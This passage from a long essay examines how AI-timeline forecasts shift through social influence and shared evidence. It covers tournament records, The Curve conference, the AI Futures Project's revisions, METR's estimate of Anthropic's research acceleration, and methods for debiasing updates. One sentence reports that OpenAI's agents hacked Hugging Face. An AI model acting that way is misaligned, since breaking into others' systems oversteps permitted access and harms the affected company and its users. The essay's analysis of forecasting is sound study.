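The experts were wrong too, but less so. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which is the product of the ratios between the two columns. If their correlation is 0.8 (an invented figure), the four results count as about 1.2 independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 3.4, which still favours the experts about as strongly as a single good test would.

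Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

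The climate technology questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared when all the questions were combined. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the domain experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

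The institute also compared people's accuracy on these short-run questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters had a better record. Making accurate short-run forecasts for four months may require different skills from accurately forecasting the end of the century.

### The same people, a year later

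The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, unlike the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, which compared different people at different times. It began in summer 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions every month.

In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. It repeated the question about nine months later, in April and May 2026.

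| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups halved. On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

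If social immersion were the main reason people update, the experts might have been expected to move more, since many of them work among people who talk about AI. The panel suggests a simpler explanation, that superforecasters moved more because they started lower and had more to correct once the evidence came in. Tetlock and colleagues predicted in 2014 that tournaments would bring opposing camps closer together when the evidence decisively favoured one side. Hardly any evidence arrived while people were arguing in the 2022 tournament, but a great deal arrived in 2025 and 2026.

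Still, panelists read the same news and many know one another, so the survey cannot rule out a shared change of mood. There was also a lot of disagreement that the averages don't show. Among the returning experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

In 2025, one of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and a critic on the EA Forum objected that even the slow one was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents had no option for anything less. A member of the institute's team replied that the institute had asked respondents for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress. The objection now looks weaker in one respect, because in the slow scenario AI would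 also rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, and AI had gone well past that in mathematics by the autumn of 2026.

A second criticism was harder to answer. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had actually asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario when they looked back at the end of 2030.

An expert's probability that progress will be rapid is different from the percentage of panelists the expert expects to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will be unmistakably rapid and a 40% chance that it will be unmistakably slow. Nearly every panelist will choose "rapid" in the first case, and hardly any will in the second. If asked for the most likely percentage, the expert should answer close to 100, and nobody could infer the 60% probability from that answer.

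The institute accepted the point and revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its 2026 question about AGI did ask for a probability, but it was the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Respondents had to forecast both what AI would be able to do and what their fellow panelists would say about it.

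### Todd's comparison of forecasts and outcomes

The widest recent comparison, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), checks forecasts from the previous two years against what had happened by October 2026. Todd writes about AI forecasts and sits on the panel.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
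| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

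Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

This is one writer's selection, and Todd had some interest in the result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he also reports his own failures, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. The pattern did not extend to the economy, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on growth and employment by now.

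He gives two reasons for his errors, neither of which involves social pressure. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores are a poor guide to how soon high ones will follow.

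The mathematics forecast is the most striking error in the table. These researchers had published at leading AI conferences, yet their median estimate was almost 30 years for something that happened in under two. Respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had put such a result 27 years away, so a year of progress had not brought the predicted date any closer. Knowing machine learning was evidently not enough to forecast the result well, and the people who came closest worked at the companies building the largest models or followed those models closely.

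### Whether being close to AI improves a forecast

In 2022, a reader who accepted AI Impacts' argument that AI experts lean towards optimism would have adjusted the experts' forecasts towards those of outsiders. For the four AI results in the persuasion tournament, this would have meant moving from the experts' 24.6% towards the superforecasters' 9.7%, which was further from what happened. The experts may well have been a selected group, but it was a mistake to treat the superforecasters as a neutral standard for correcting them.

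The experts' better performance is only weak evidence that they understood AI better, because they may simply have been more optimistic at a time when progress was fast. Suppose that when progress is fast, experts who know more than outsiders have a 90% chance of beating them, and experts who are merely more optimistic have an 80% chance. The experts' win then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of knowledge. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar ratio, because both explanations predict that the experts would win.

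A period or subject in which progress fell short of expectations would better distinguish between these explanations. Climate technology is the closest case in these data, and domain experts were less accurate there because they were more optimistic. This slightly favours the optimism explanation, but it rests on only two questions, and knowledge of AI does not help in forecasting the price of hydrogen.

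The best sign that forecasters understand AI would be an ability to tell which parts of it will advance quickly and which will stall. The experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but they could have done so just by expecting fast progress in general. Steinhardt's contest is better evidence of the experts' knowledge, because the machine-learning researchers learned from a year of feedback and the superforecasters apparently did not.

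The conference-goer should therefore not automatically move her forecast back towards 2034 because the guests were insiders. Insiders have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. But she should not count several years of fast progress as separate successes for them, just as she should not count thirty guests who read the same essay as thirty separate opinions.

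The next large set of questions from the persuasion tournament will resolve in 2030. One of them, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, is close to a timeline question. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of 9 if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99/91) if he does not, which would do little to settle who forecasts AI better.

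## Reports of changed minds from conferences, communities and forecasting teams

Tournament records contain people's forecasts and scores, but little about the conversations and friendships behind them. First-hand reports fill some of that gap. Like case reports in medicine, they can show that an effect sometimes occurs, but not how often. The people who write them are also a selected group, since most conference guests publish nothing afterwards.

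### Who attends The Curve

The conference-goer's weekend closely resembles The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, California. The first one had 220 attendees in 2024, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), an announcement on the organisers' blog. About 350 people attended in October 2025, and the third conference took place from 2 to 4 October 2026.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, which runs the event, describes how it chooses guests on a page titled *The Curve*. Attendance is by invitation, but people can apply or recommend a friend. The organisers try to mix views and professions, and the 2026 speakers included AI company executives, union leaders, members of Congress and critics of the industry. They also list what guests have in common, beginning with "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology". The guests therefore disagree much less about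 how important AI will be than about what to do about it.

The format gives guests a lot of personal contact. The organisers encourage them to skip sessions to talk, provide seven meals, and keep the venue open late. Many sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps speakers be frank but makes double counting hard to avoid. If two guests each write that someone at a leading AI company expects a crisis in 2027, a reader can't tell whether both heard the same person.

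Mowshowitz's *Bending the Curve* (2025) describes a board at the 2025 conference where guests used pins to rate AI's importance. The scale resembled the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel, and a 10 meant a change as large as the rise of the human species. Most of the dozens of pins were at 10, and only one was as low as 8, the level of electricity. The person who set up the board explained in a comment that the pin at 8 was a sample, placed in the mistaken belief that some guests would choose a lower number.

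The experts on the institute's panel had given an average answer of just under 8 that summer. The comparison is rough, because they were asked about AI's impact by 2040 and the board may not have had a deadline. But selection of who attended is the most likely explanation for why nobody there chose 8. Guests could also see the earlier pins before adding their own, so some of the agreement may have come from copying. Mowshowitz commented that anyone aware enough of the situation to show up would be aware of the situation, treating the selection as a sign of knowledge.

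### What guests wrote afterwards

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, attended The Curve in 2025 and described it in *Thoughts on The Curve* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He found it crazy that nobody was discussing how the models worked and that "everyone here is totally convinced that AGI is coming soon". He wrote that his own views had hardly changed, but that repeating his arguments had helped him refine them. This fits the experiments in which repeatedly stating an opinion strengthened it, though here the opinion was a dissenting one.

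Lambert also expected AI to take over the whole job of a research engineer, who implements and tests other people's ideas, in three to seven years, but did not expect it to fully automate AI researchers in the next five to ten. Neither forecast period has ended. He expected the growing complexity of AI systems to slow progress, making it look steady over the long run.

That last forecast looks wrong so far. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, the month Lambert was writing. On this point, the people in the room whose influence Lambert resisted were closer to the truth.

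Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, attended the same conference. He took part in a role-playing exercise run by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts appear below, and sat on a panel with the AI sceptic Gary Marcus. Lee thought that people who consider AI practically useless were less well represented than people who expect AGI soon. He kept his own middle position after the conference and wrote that human-level intelligence was not very close.

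Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, gave a longer account in *What I Saw Around The Curve*. He changed his mind on a different question, coming to think that making large numbers of interacting AI systems work well together mattered more than aligning each model. He admitted that this view applied a way of thinking he already liked.

Pariser also described a session in which Kokotajlo and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology", looked for common ground. Both thought that the coding tasks AI could do on its own might quadruple in size within a year. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and a colleague estimated that the size was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, or growing six- to eightfold in a year. The fourfold figure was probably a minimum for Kokotajlo, but someone who trusted it because an enthusiast and a sceptic agreed on it would have underestimated the growth.

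For Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, the organisers collected shorter comments from eight guests. Several said they had learned something, such as how much conservatives and AI safety researchers had in common, but none reported a new date for AGI. Nobody in these 2025 accounts describes a shift like the conference-goer's four years. This is weak evidence that such shifts are rare, because most of the writers already had established public positions. A congressional aide hearing the arguments for the first time would be more likely to change their mind and less likely to publish an essay about it.

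### The same conference a year later

Pariser returned in 2026 and wrote *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*. His two accounts allow a rough comparison.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Friendly and "slightly doomy" | Friendly on the surface, with dread "bordering on panic" underneath |
| When AI will build better AI with little human help | Possibly a few years away, possibly much longer | Most people he spoke with seemed to accept a scenario for 2027 |
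| Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher | AI's abilities may always be uneven | Superintelligence, possibly uneven, in perhaps 5 to 10 years |

The difference between the two years is more informative than either account alone. Both conferences had the same venue and organisers and a similar format, so neither the selection of guests nor long evenings among believers can easily explain why guests expected so much more in 2026. Something outside the conference had probably changed. But the guest list had also changed, and Pariser warned that he saw only a small part of the event.

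Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, also found the mood more urgent and gave two explanations. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of their progress towards AI that can develop its successors. Newton, a journalist, disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. These events were public, so a person could learn about them without going to Berkeley, but discussing them with worried people for three days could still lead someone to update too far.

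### The pull of the Bay Area

The Curve lasts only a weekend, but many people who work on AI live among others who share their views. During a break in the 2025 conference, Mowshowitz went to a nearby restaurant where the only other customers were two women discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. One of them was reading a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. A visitor who stayed in the area for a few months might hear the same arguments at work, at home and in restaurants, and count each conversation as new evidence for them.

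Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* describes the appeal of feeling that one has joined a hidden conversation about how AI and the world will develop, which the writer felt most strongly at The Curve. That feeling could lead a visitor to give a remark extra weight just because it seemed to come from an insider. Some insiders do know more than the public, so the visitor needs to ask what a particular person has seen rather than how well connected they seem.

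In 2019, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that predicting early dates brings money and status. If AGI is near, companies that build AI and groups that study its dangers both look more deserving of funds, and people whose jobs depend on that belief may find it hard to doubt. She described an organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help others build AGI sooner, which left outsiders with no way to check the claim.

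Taylor's argument is about how people arrive at early dates, so it could be correct even if those dates prove right. Twenty years from 2019 is 2039, six years later than the median Metaculus forecasters gave in February 2026.

The reply to Taylor is that people also face pressure to give later dates. In 2019, a researcher who gave 2030 as their date risked looking like a crank to academic colleagues and to funders outside the field. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses forecasting, complained that forecasts either sound too absurd for anyone to act on or are softened to be more palatable. The same person may feel pressure to give an earlier date at a Berkeley dinner and a later one in front of a university committee. We therefore cannot tell from incentives which way someone's published date is biased unless we know whose approval that person wanted.

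Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and gave a median arrival date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. One suggestion is that wanting to seem reasonable kept her first dates late, and that social pressure pulled them earlier once her community became more alarmed.

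Cotra gave other reasons for her update. She now had in mind a lower and more specific bar, AI that could speed up AI research itself. She also thought a model might reach this bar with less demanding training than she had assumed, and she had seen larger models keep improving, sometimes surprisingly fast. Moving from 15% to 35% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3, which two years of rapid progress could plausibly provide. Part of the change also came from the lower bar, which brings the date forward even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

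These reasons are enough to explain the change without social influence, but they do not rule it out, since Cotra had to use judgement in choosing both the bar and the training assumptions. To show that pressure had kept her dates late, someone would need evidence that in 2020 she privately expected transformative AI sooner than she said in public.

### Forecasters who changed direction twice

Timelines had shortened by 2023, and published forecasts let readers track some individuals' views from then on. In a LessWrong dialogue that November, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. All three followed AI closely and had read one another's arguments, so contact with the same community had not led them to agree.

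Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he moved his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028 between the project's start in summer 2024 and publication. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year.

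Many people with short timelines moved to later dates during 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which had not happened. For example, AI might have been completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August, but it fell well short of that. On METR's tests, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but less than some people had expected, so they still had reason to move their dates later.

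In 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier again. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, is AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

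| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept up the fast trend on METR's tests and METR had revised its method in a way that made the trend look steeper. He also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

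The first revision rests mainly on measurements and the second mainly on an impression, which a forecaster could more easily pick up from excited colleagues. Cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at four months per doubling. By this rough calculation, the impression accounts for about a third of Kokotajlo's shift of roughly a year and a half. The project's own model is more complicated, so the true share will differ.

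The project also gave some weight to what AI company researchers said in public and in private. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, this would be good evidence against one arriving by then, so the fact that some do must be evidence in favour. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, but the evidence is weak because, with so many researchers at these companies, a few would probably expect early automation whether or not it was coming. The project said it did not put much weight on the point.

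*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports a case in which deference pushed a forecast later. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested that the gain in coding speed from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower. He also took into account a METR study of software developers that found a much smaller gain. METR believed its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

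Forecasters can also revise their dates just by thinking again. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared his medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after rechecking his own numbers. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Some of the year-to-year movement in published timelines is probably noise of this kind rather than a response to evidence or social influence.

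### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The project could also learn from a public record, because *AI 2027* made many measurable predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on these measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they put the figure at about 75%, and in August their team gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power.

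The average depends on which predictions it includes. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that AI had sped up programmers by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point, and that much of the 65% average came from benchmark scores and data centres. The reply was that AI companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction when the project graded it, had since exceeded the prediction.

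These figures predate the METR report. In November the project concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Progress can be behind the scenario on a broad set of measures and ahead of it on this one. *AI 2027* treats this measure as especially important because faster research would speed up everything else.

### The shift of November 2026

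In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They named the METR report, published five days earlier, as the largest influence. METR thought that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the team estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of the team's own August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

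Lifland's change was especially big. In August he gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, so his probability of the harder milestone by the end of that year may have been around 15%. To reach just over 50%, he would need a likelihood ratio of about 6. A ratio that large is plausible if the speed-up really is 1.7 times, because his earlier model had nearly ruled out such a speed-up, but the ratio should be far smaller if METR's estimate is much too high.

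Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed were as low as 1.3 times the historical rate or as high as 3 times.

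The AI Futures team supported its new date with several methods. Extending recent trends in research skill, staff-reported productivity and the automation of Anthropic's tasks gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The team's full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gave February 2027, or somewhat later when the team also required it to match a slower speed-up in May. These dates are not independent, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and several use METR's estimate directly. In August, the team had also been encouraged that three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasts moved sharply within three months.

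News of the METR report spread much as a remark does at a conference. Scripps News carried an Associated Press story on the day the report was published. On 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines, and the AI Futures Project published its post a day later. Someone who read all three would have seen the same estimate three times. Mowshowitz also called the acceleration obvious, so by his own account the report should have moved him very little.

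### Contagion or shared evidence

When several forecasters change their dates at around the same time, they may be influencing one another or responding to the same evidence. Four kinds of information can help distinguish these explanations, though none is decisive for the swings of 2025 and 2026.

One difference is timing. Contagion should move dates after meetings or after a prominent person changes position, whereas shared evidence should move them soon after it comes out. The move to later dates in 2025 fits shared evidence better. Greenblatt wrote his post in the month GPT-5 came out, and Mowshowitz described the trend as well under way by the time of The Curve that October. Kokotajlo's forecast from around December gave a later date than his spring forecast, although he had spent the weekend of The Curve among people convinced that AGI was near and group polarisation would have predicted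 an earlier date.

The timing of the later swing is harder to interpret. The April 2026 update followed new models and the November update followed the METR report, as we would expect if forecasters were responding to shared evidence. But most of the people Pariser spoke with at The Curve had accepted a 2027 scenario a month before METR published its report. The report can't have caused the mood at the conference, though that mood may have made forecasters more willing to accept its findings.

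Stated reasons help when they are specific enough to check. Greenblatt's doubling times and the April revision of METR's trend can be checked, but Kokotajlo's impression of a single model cannot. Stated reasons can also leave out social influence, since people influenced by their friends will usually remember an argument, not the friendship. In August, the three forecasters' medians for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. In November they agreed on 2027, which could reflect strong evidence, discussion within a small team, or both.

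People outside the network provide a better comparison. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, most of whom have no obvious connection to The Curve, also raised their expectations of AI between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and by more than the experts did. That supports shared evidence over contagion among friends in Berkeley as the explanation for the first part of the swing. The panel began too late to show whether outsiders' timelines had lengthened earlier in 2025, and its spring survey came too early to test the November shift.

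The people in this network are closely connected. Greenblatt debated automation with Lambert over dinner at The Curve, and Greenblatt's private estimates influenced Kokotajlo's forecast. If all three later revise their timelines in the same direction, their revisions should count as fewer than three independent pieces of evidence.

The last kind of information is private. People with access to unpublished results may change their views first for good reasons, but from outside this looks much like social contagion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had such access during eleven weeks at Anthropic, where its team did the work of between two and three full-time employees, examined internal data and interviewed staff about fifteen times. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published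 report, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

This is close to the situation Taylor described in 2019, when an organisation said that its reasons for expecting AGI soon were too dangerous to share. In this case, however, an outside group saw the evidence, told readers that material was missing and gave a wide range of uncertainty. METR also reached its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it assessed was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

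Anthropic's public and private statements also differed in tone. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2 in its public August report, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. A guest at The Curve who talked with the right employee could therefore have learned real information that the public report left out.

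But METR's staff were also immersed, spending eleven weeks working at Anthropic, whose employees expect rapid progress. They wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed could be interpreted in more than one way, and people are most easily influenced by those around them when evidence is ambiguous. Readers can compare METR's benchmark estimate with the lower figure for all developers, but only another group with the same access and less contact with Anthropic's staff could test METR's interpretation of the other evidence.

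## Practices that reduce the bias, and the evidence for them

The conference-goer can examine what contributed to her four-year update and prepare for the next conference so that its effect is easier to judge, though she cannot repeat the last one without the dinners to see what she would have forecast. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on trivia questions, office decisions and geopolitical events, so the evidence that they help with AI timelines is indirect.

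### Before the meeting

Before she travels, she should write down the milestone she is forecasting and her full probability distribution for when it will arrive, for example 10% by the end of 2028, 30% by 2030, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2050. This takes about half an hour. The record stops her from later misremembering her old view as closer to her new one, and it helps her notice when a speaker's date refers to an easier milestone than hers.

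She should also list what she expects to hear if the milestone is near and if it is not. Suppose she thinks someone is 28% likely to demonstrate an AI that ran a research project for several weeks unaided if the milestone arrives by 2030, and 20% likely if it arrives later. Seeing the demonstration would have a likelihood ratio of 0.28/0.20, or 1.4. Not seeing it would have a ratio of 0.72/0.80, or 0.9, which is weak evidence for a later date. Without the list, she would probably never count the lack of a demonstration as evidence.

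Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments also choose in advance which events would make them reassess their plans. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either event would require revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. Choosing the events early also makes it harder for a sceptic to explain them away when they happen.

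### During the meeting

If people give their estimates privately before they talk, the first speaker cannot start a cascade. The Delphi method extends this over several rounds. A facilitator collects written estimates and reasons, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks for new estimates. The group's answer is usually the median or average of the last round. A simpler version, the nominal group technique, has people estimate alone, discuss the question in person, and estimate alone again.

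Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than the combined estimates of people who had not interacted. They did worse in two and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions differ from the original method, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive.

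A later experiment was less favourable. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, put 227 students into 44 small groups to answer ten factual questions. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, although eight experts consulted beforehand had collectively ranked ordinary meetings last. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. Delphi groups also beat a simple average of people's separate estimates, while nominal groups and prediction markets hardly did.

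The students preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, and people who have travelled to a conference probably would too. Delphi also needs a good facilitator because participants depend on that person for information, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. A simpler option is for the speaker who asked for a show of hands to have guests write a date on a card first, and then read out every card.

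Reading out the cards is probably safer than announcing their average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) reports experiments in which people followed an average more than a full list of the same estimates, and the difference grew with the number of estimates. In a room full of believers, an average would give a skewed figure extra influence. For the discussion itself, Becker and colleagues recommend making sure everyone participates equally, or splitting people into small groups with overlapping membership so that nobody can dominate.

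The conference-goer may have no say in the format, but she can ask each person where their date came from, even if asking is awkward. A commenter on a 2022 EA Forum post about deference recalled that in 2018, more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. A couple of them said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter no longer remembered the threshold, but recalled that AI had reached it about a year later. The opinions had come largely from one well-informed person, so together they deserved about as much weight as his opinion alone, which was still substantial.

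She should also look for people from separate groups, as the results from Buenos Aires suggest. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment in which people whose groups started with a stronger shared bias made worse predictions, even after accounting for each person's own bias. People in those groups also gave more weight to their peers.

If everyone available belongs to the same group, one extra question may help. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes asking people both for their own estimate and for what they think the others will say on average. Someone who knows something that the others don't will expect the others to give a different answer, so the gap between the two averages shows which way the private information points. The corrected estimate is

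3 × (average of people's own estimates) − 2 × (average of their predictions about the others)

If the guests say 2030 on average but expect the others to say 2029, the corrected date is 2032. The method suits one-off forecasts by people with no track record, as most AI timelines are. However, it corrects for information that everyone shares, so it would not remove the bias if the choice of guests had also filtered the private information in the group.

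### A ledger for the update

After returning home from a conference, an attendee can sort what she heard into public facts, private facts, arguments and bare opinions. A public fact should change her view only if it was new to her. She should count a private fact once, however many people repeat it, and ask whether she would also have heard about a disappointing result. She should look for the best reply to each argument, since the person who made it may not have mentioned the counterarguments. She should discount bare opinions to account for selection effects and shared sources.

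She then gives each item two likelihood ratios, one for how much it seems to have moved her at the time and one for how much it should have. The numbers below are invented.

| What she heard | At the time | After checking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact: test scores in the opening talk | 1.1 | 1.0 | She had read them in the spring, so her 30% already reflected them |
| Private fact: the engineer's unpublished result | 1.5 | 1.5 | It was new to her and he showed her the data |
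| The same result from four people at breakfast | 1.1 | 1.0 | All four had heard it from the engineer |
| Argument: AI will soon speed up AI research | 1.2 | 1.3 | The published figures were stronger than the speaker had said |
| Argument: many jobs leave little data to train AI on | 1.0 | 0.9 | She had forgotten it until she read her notes |
| Bare opinions: 24 of 30 hands for "within five years" | 1.1 | 1.1 | Believers were more likely to attend, but some had seen unpublished results |
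| No demonstration of a weeks-long research project | 1.0 | 0.9 | It was on the list she wrote beforehand |
| **Product** | **2.4** | **1.7** | |

A ratio of 2.4 raises her probability from 30% to about 50%, which is the update she made, while a ratio of 1.7 raises it to about 43%. If she interpolates between her old and new forecasts, 43% by 2030 corresponds to a median between 2031 and 2032, so the evidence supports about two and a half years of the four-year shift in her median.

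This answer is sensitive to the ratios she chooses. If the engineer showed her the best of a dozen experiments, the ratio for his result may be only 1.2, and her probability falls to 37%. If the guests had seen many different unpublished results, the ratio for their show of hands might be 2, and her probability rises to 58%, which is further than the conference moved her. The ledger is useful mainly because it helps her decide what to find out next. In this case, she could ask the engineer how many experiments his team ran.

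Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the items are independent. If the engineer's result was an example of AI speeding up research, she should judge it together with that argument. The exercise takes an evening and can make guesses look like measurements. The evidence for it is indirect. Enke found that a simple reminder to think about missing information halved selection neglect, but that is very different from testing a ledger on people's timelines.

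### Considering the opposite, then waiting

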